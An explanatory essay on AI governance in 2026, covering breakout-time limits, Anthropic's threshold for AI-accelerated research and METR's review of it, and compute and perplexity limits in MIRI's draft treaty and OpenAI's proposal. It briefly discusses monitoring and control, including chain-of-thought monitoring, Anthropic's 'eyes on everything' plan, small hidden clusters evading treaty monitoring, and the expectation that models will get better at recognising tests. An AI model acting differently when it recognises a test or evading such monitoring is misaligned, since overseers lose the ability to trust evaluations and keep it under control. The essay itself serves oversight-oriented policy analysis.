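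Much of this disagreement is about how long safety would take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects safety to take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so some international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This partly addresses Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. Häggström, however, thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

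An immediate stop seems less arbitrary than a waiting period, because the present is the same for everyone. But it is easy to postpone, since tomorrow would be just as natural a date and one more day of research never seems to make much difference. Rivals will also be at different levels when they stop, so freezing each where it is would preserve the leader's advantage. Letting the others catch up first would require a capability line at the leader's level.

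They also have to agree on what to stop. For example, Anthropic postponed pretraining for six weeks but continued its other research. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

An immediate stop avoids having to choose a capability level at the beginning, but a temporary stop still needs a standard for ending it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Rivals could easily disagree about how much better is good enough, and the one that was behind when they stopped might be in more of a hurry to start again.

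### Breakout time

A stop or a speed limit can also fail because someone secretly breaks it. A proposal from September 2026 addresses this with an idea from nuclear diplomacy called breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from what a deal allows to a weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time to at least a year, so that other governments would have a chance to notice and respond.

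For AI, the limit would be the most capable model that still leaves a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from building a dangerous one. A dangerous model here is one that can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. A model just above the limit might be harmless, but it would leave too little time to catch someone using it to build a dangerous one.

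This directly answers the fifth step of the argument, that recognition comes too late. Recognising a violation afterwards is good enough if the breakout time is longer than the detection lag plus the time governments need to act. If governments take six months to discover a secret project and another six to shut it down, they need a breakout time of more than a year. They could run exercises to find out how quickly they detect and respond, so the number of years is less arbitrary than the number of days in a waiting period.

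Turning that time into a limit on capability is much harder, because better AI can speed up the rest of the work, whereas half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the other half. Suppose danger lies six doublings away in the growth model with a first doubling of six months. If φ is 0.2, a violator comes within a year of danger between the second and third doublings, but if φ is −0.2, this happens only after the fifth. Current estimates of the returns to research don't rule out either value. The six doublings are also an assumption, and no one can calculate how long it would take to reach the danger without knowing where it lies.

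The proposal deals with this uncertainty by leaving a wide margin. If regulators aim for three years and the true figure is one, institutions still have a year to react. The one-year figure is admittedly somewhat arbitrary, chosen partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

A margin this wide would have required companies to give up models they had already built. The proposal estimated that full self-improvement was only one to two years away in September 2026, so the most advanced models had already passed the limit. The suggested remedy was to destroy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But models that anyone could download were only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time further by restricting chips, since a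 violator with fewer chips would make slower progress.

The limit would also have to change as training methods improved. If someone published a way to make training 20% more efficient, violators could build a dangerous model sooner, and regulators might have to order companies to destroy a model that regulators had previously allowed. Each order would depend on a new estimate of the breakout time, and the company or country with the best models would have the most to lose by accepting it.

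## How Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration was recognised in 2026

Waiting periods, pauses and breakout times all work better if someone notices when AI starts to speed up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic tried to detect this within the company, under nearly ideal conditions. It had chosen a warning threshold in advance, had all its own data, and let an outside evaluator examine much of that data. It reported in August that it was still below the threshold, and on 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

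### What would count as a crossing

The threshold belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, which took effect on 8 July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace at which its models improve:

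- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a year of progress that would have taken two years at the baseline pace.
- For the baseline, it looks both at the progress it would expect without much help from AI and at the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
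- The trend, if it continued, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already included a test for two years' progress in one year, but it measured progress by training compute, adjusted for better methods, and compared it with the average pace between 2018 and 2024. The newer baseline is how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which is harder to establish because nobody can observe it.

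Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February 2026. In a risk report that month, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, the staff survey Anthropic cited was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

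Version 3.4 covers that possibility, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes. By Anthropic's dates, version 3.4 was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months. Rivals who wanted to rely on such a threshold would have to watch for changes in its wording as well as the company's progress.

Doubling the pace of progress is an arbitrary threshold, because research does not change in kind when it goes twice as fast. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and AI could plausibly reach it while people still did much of the research.

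### From "not yet" to "met"

The August report covered models up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing most of the code that went into Anthropic's products, but the company didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (14 August 2026).

Anthropic was less definite in private than in public about whether the speed-up from AI was still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the version that METR read. In public, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's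 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

An estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, but only by 1.5%, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Any arbitrary line on an imprecise scale has this drawback, because a company close to the line can truthfully report that its best estimate is on the convenient side.

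On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company judged in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's abilities and risks, that the model's effect on the pace of AI research was "in line with current trends", which was reassuring only if those trends were themselves reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more by late September and at about 1.7 in a later system card.

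Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, for which it had to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. It revised the passage about acceleration twice in 15 days:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote in its prospectus |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
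| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

METR published two reports on 5 November, between the last two filings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

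On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the company wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before. A day later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all.

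The two statements can both be true, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about the company's rate of progress. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted the earlier sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had crossed its own safety threshold had to read a share prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank there.

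In August, Anthropic looked mainly at indicators of progress so far and found them slightly short of the threshold. In November, it counted progress that it expected but hadn't yet seen. It did not rewrite the threshold to do this, because version 3.4 already allowed it to "observe or expect" a doubling.

There is a good reason to rely on forecasts. Benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, and in its filing Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A threshold that refers to a year's progress could take most of a year to confirm by observation alone. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A rival could reasonably wonder whether a company that can use private forecasts to declare a threshold met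 could also use them to declare that it hadn't met one.

### What METR examined

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first of its November reports to consult on the acceleration itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from training runs, and figures for computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

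The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast this index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards:

| What METR looked at | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
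| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

If we treat the interval in the top row as a spread of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. But Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

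METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any recovery look like acceleration. But the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, so a single lucky jump is a less likely explanation.

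Those unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. Competitors and governments normally see only the public models, and they see them late. METR (2026) had finished its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released it, and already thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check.

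### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A doubling of progress counts towards the threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this figure substantially uncertain, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes it as tentative.

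Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the faster progress.

The 80% matters because the policy has two baselines, Anthropic's old pace of progress and the pace it would expect without AI. If progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has therefore multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is short of doubling the pace expected without AI. To double that pace with the same 80% share, Anthropic would need to progress at about 2.7 times its old pace, which is near the top of METR's range.

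According to Benzinga, Anthropic was comparing its research in August with research done without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares Anthropic with its own past. "Not yet twice" and "about twice" may therefore differ partly because they use different baselines, and two rivals who adopted this threshold could disagree about whether it had been crossed even if they accepted every number.

Readers can't do much to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still report that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and its own team wasn't unanimous.

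### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted parts.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves both because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose methods and compute used to supply one unit of progress each. Doubling the total to four units while compute still supplies one requires three units from methods, or three times as many as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, the same arithmetic gives 2.5 times. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to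 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't supply more compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate at which researchers find better methods rises with the square root of their labour. To find them two to three times as fast, researchers therefore need four to nine times as much labour.

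The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which means researchers have to keep speeding up just to maintain the new pace. In the growth model, with Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the returns to research, each extra doubling of software requires about 1.8 times as much labour, so one doubling would turn a sixfold increase into an elevenfold one. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

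She means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days to work for each day that passed outside. This is different from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result is very sensitive to METR's figure for overall progress. The table repeats the first two steps for the low, middle and high values, assuming that better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration:

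| Overall progress | Progress in methods | Researcher speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The equal weighting of labour and experiments matters about as much. Cotra's factor of two to three would require about 3 to 5 times as much labour if labour had twice the weight of experiments, and 8 to 27 times as much if it had half the weight.

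Her estimate is fairly close to that of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But their figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and METR had warned Anthropic in May that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

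Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers because progress speeds up much less than productivity does. Researchers who work twice as fast find better methods only about 1.4 times as fast, which makes overall progress 20 to 28% faster. In July, Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From the amount of code its contributors were merging, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. If output had only slightly more than doubled, Anthropic would still have been well below its threshold.

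Some well-informed people had expected much less acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work even four times as fast, and said that believing it would radically shorten its forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise supports the claim that even experts watching for a speed-up can underestimate it while it is happening. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, though, and pointed out that people inside the companies had been saying much the same in public.

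Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company announced this four days later. She also thought that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, we might expect other leading companies to see it too. OpenAI published figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

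This is rapid improvement, but it doesn't show whether overall progress has sped up. It takes at least three measurements to show that something is rising faster, because two can show only that it has risen. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve, in which case the figures understate the progress.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, yet the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief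 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* covered an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Anthropic may have been ahead in using AI for research, or the three companies may have been in similar positions and measured them differently, since one reported a share of tasks and the other two used their own indexes. METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers fits either explanation. The companies would be easier to compare if one evaluator applied the same method to all three.

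In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks internal data from OpenAI and Google show that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He used benchmark scores to estimate how long a task the companies' models should be able to complete 80% of the time. The estimated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's managed. Real research is messier than a benchmark, with unclear goals and results that are hard to grade.

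A constant exaggeration would not affect METR's conclusion much, because it would not change the measured rate of improvement. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If benchmark scores are rising faster than useful work, a doubling on AECI may correspond to less than a doubling in the ability to do research. METR limited its claim to "well-specified tasks" for a similar reason.

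### How long the recognition took

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, it took 118 days to announce the crossing. Quite different figures are also defensible. Dating the crossing from the start of the faster AECI trend, around October 2025, gives a lag of about a year. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards a crossing after July, which would make the lag shorter than 118 days. And if Anthropic declared the threshold met because of progress it expected but had not yet made, it may have recognised the crossing before it happened.

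Whether four months is too long a delay depends on how fast AI advances afterwards. If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right and superintelligence arrives by early November 2027, about a quarter of the time between July 2026 and that date had passed before the announcement. If limited compute or harder problems slow AI research, the delay will have done little damage. Neither METR nor Anthropic can tell from the current figures which will happen.

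This is somewhat encouraging for people who expect warning signs to come first, because the threshold gave a warning while, in METR's view, AI was still unlikely to be able to do AI research entirely on its own. METR also had something definite to dispute because the number had been written down beforehand. Anthropic would very likely not have revised its prospectus so quickly if it had never promised to watch for a doubling.

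Some evidence also supports the opposite view, that a competitor has little chance of spotting an acceleration from outside. Anthropic has complete access to its own data, yet it admitted that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR knew far more than any competitor would, and it still judged the crossing in July to be no more than plausible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so the next crossing may be harder to recognise.

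Much of the public's delay was simply a delay in publication. Anthropic had an estimate close to two by August, but the public didn't learn this until METR's reports came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the press covered the public version. Companies could shorten such delays by publishing their figures sooner.

AI companies have a reason to withhold such evidence, however. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. This is awkward for rivals trying to restrain each other, because the evidence that would convince a competitor that a threshold has been crossed might also help it catch up. An evaluator that both sides trust could share its conclusion without the evidence. METR did roughly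 that, but the companies would have to accept conclusions as uncertain as "about 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising".

Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

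## How well training compute and perplexity track what a limit is meant to prevent

Anthropic's threshold was close to the danger the company was worried about, which made it hard to measure. An upstream line is further from the danger but uses a quantity that people can measure earlier. A bridge's weight limit is similar. Nobody can find out exactly what load the bridge will bear without breaking it, but a driver can weigh a lorry before setting off. The limit works as long as drivers can weigh their lorries in time, the police can check the weights, and the bridge doesn't get weaker. For AI, the two most developed equivalents of weight are training compute and perplexity.

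### Why companies know the compute in advance

Training a language model of the usual kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

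Developers choose both numbers before they start, since they have to reserve enough chips for long enough.

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the compute limits in the draft treaty from Scher's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers discover what a model can do only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain. This is a central reason for limiting compute instead. Developers can also cross a capability threshold by accident, whereas it would be hard to accidentally use ten times the planned number of operations.

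Compute also gives inspectors something physical to check. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them working at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in the same time. MIRI points out that the larger cluster is much easier to notice.

Training compute is easy to check only with access to the chips or company records, so outsiders have to guess. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If well-informed observers get this wrong for one of the most closely watched companies, a rival probably can't rely on outside estimates.

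### The numbers in the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty divides training into bands:

| Training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No declaration needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer declares the run and gets approval; a governing body monitors it and can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, including those above the ban's limit. The treaty also allows exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the parties could change its limits later.

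The ban starts far below the amount of compute used to train frontier models. When MIRI explained the ban, even near-frontier models that anyone could download had used more than the limit, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI thinks that even the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It still sets the limit as low as 10²⁴ because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that could do AI research by itself, and because frontier models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities. A limit that is too low would rule out a lot of useful AI, but MIRI considers one that is too high much worse. Even so, it describes 10²⁴ as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below that limit with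 the methods and data available when the treaty starts.

MIRI wants the monitoring line high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by mistake, but low enough that inspectors can watch runs well before they reach the ban. The treaty would monitor clusters of 16 H100s or more, although MIRI admits that nobody can reliably detect clusters that small. It calculates that 16 of these chips, running constantly at full theoretical speed, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴. At 40% of that speed, they would need five years. The same 16 chips could reach the monitoring line in about 18 days, so a small hidden cluster could easily evade monitoring but would struggle to breach the ban.

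Existing laws use much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, a rule that relies on companies knowing their compute beforehand. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. Both laws use the threshold to decide who has to manage and report risks, and neither prohibits training a larger model. Their thresholds can therefore be less accurate than the one in MIRI's treaty. A slight error in these laws would give some company unnecessary paperwork or exempt one that should report, while an error in the treaty could let someone build a superintelligence legally.

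### How better methods wear the line away

A fixed amount of compute produces better AI every year, because researchers find more efficient ways to train. In terms of the bridge, the sign stays the same while the bridge weakens. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

log 10 / log g years

MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor (g) of about 3 each year, so a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated g at about 6. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁴ after about 1.3 years. The European and Californian thresholds also differ by a factor of ten, so better methods would make up the difference between them in the same time.

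MIRI expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after it wrote. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed with the original methods to match a run at the 10²⁴ limit:

| Years of better methods | If efficiency triples each year | If it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

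After a year in which training efficiency improved sixfold, a model trained within the limit could match what gpt-oss-120B's training compute could produce at the start of that year. This is another reason for MIRI to set a low initial limit.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that California's threshold has already eroded. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they are not frontier models by California's definition, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan also thinks that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capabilities. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so restricting a company's total supply of chips might slow it down even where a limit on each training run does not.

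A limit would also erode faster during the self-improvement it is supposed to prevent. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers now find better methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to. If that applied to the sixfold rate, a tenfold fall would take five or six months instead of fifteen. Regulators would then have to lower the limit two or three times a year to keep it equally strict, using efficiency estimates that are usually out of date by publication.

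MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. Under its treaty, monitored runs could use only training methods that existed before it took effect, and inspectors would check the runs against a list of approved methods. If that worked, 10²⁴ operations would keep producing roughly the same AI. But restricting research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because a new training method can fit in a few pages of text and inspectors can't find it by counting chips. MIRI worries that enforcement would become harder still if AI capable of doing the research spread widely.

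Some uncertainty would remain even if research were frozen. Researchers understand the relation between compute and capability fairly well for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but much less well for later stages or for the compute a model uses while answering. There are also disputes about which compute to count. For example, if a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, it could report only the small model's compute or include some of the large model's.

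### What perplexity measures

Perplexity partly solves the erosion problem, since a more efficient pretraining run usually reaches a lower perplexity with the same compute. A limit on perplexity therefore covers better pretraining methods as well as bigger runs.

To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model some text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. Because there are four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, is the model's pretraining loss on those tokens.

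Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that this is also a measure of compression. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, one with a probability of 1/4 takes two, and so on. The four tokens therefore take eight bits in total. A better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from the intelligence gained by training a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that other AI methods mostly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's own scores, accepting that they would show competitors where the company stood. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, had tested its models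 on internal code that it kept out of their training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts them into the average probability the model gave to the correct next token, using a geometric mean and assuming natural logarithms:

| Model or range | Pretraining loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
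| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A perplexity of exactly 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss, corresponds to a loss of 0.693, which is inside Pachocki's window. It would be a round number for a limit, but the point at which OpenAI's models reach it depends on the particular code and tokens OpenAI uses for the test.

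### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies would then set a second limit with its own milestone, and so on. He expects that the usual safety checks will become less reliable as perplexity falls and that models will get better at recognising tests.

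Altman and Brockman built on this eight days later. According to Constantin, their version lets the limits loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity doesn't compare a model with people, so someone would still have to decide how much a given improvement in human abilities should lower the permitted perplexity.

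Some evidence suggests that loss predicts capability better than compute does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared language models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same kind of data, tokenization and design did about equally well on a range of tasks when their loss was equal. On some tasks, they did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, and then they started to improve.

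That result counts against the last step of the argument, that no point on a proxy is special. If a dangerous ability appears only below a certain loss, a line just above that value would not be arbitrary. However, Du and colleagues found their values by testing models on both sides of them. For an ability that no model has yet, nobody knows whether such a value exists or what it is. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale of OpenAI's graph.

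Companies can measure perplexity at any point during pretraining, and Kaplan agrees that it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. A company could watch a model approach 0.70 and stop in time. But companies can't say what a given perplexity will mean for a model's abilities. As MIRI points out in discussing compute, the loss is meaningless until someone connects it to the capabilities people care about.

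### A sudden bend in the graph

OpenAI's scores contain the kind of abrupt change that the second step of the argument treats as rare. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores and found a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one.

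The bend may exaggerate the change. Toby Ord has suggested that it could be an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI tests its models on code and newer models train on more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Even if the bend is real, we can't tell from the scores whether it comes from bigger models, better methods, or both.

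The timing matters more for rivals, because OpenAI had its scores throughout 2026 but everyone else saw them only in late November, about nine months after the bend. Even people at OpenAI could hardly have recognised a new trend from the first model that departed from the old one. The bend also isn't a natural place to set a limit, because it marks when progress sped up rather than a level of perplexity at which AI changes in kind.

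### What happens after pretraining

The biggest problem with perplexity is that it doesn't measure the effects of anything that happens after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This teaches models to write working code or solve scientific problems, and it also produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

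Kaplan compared OpenAI's published loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

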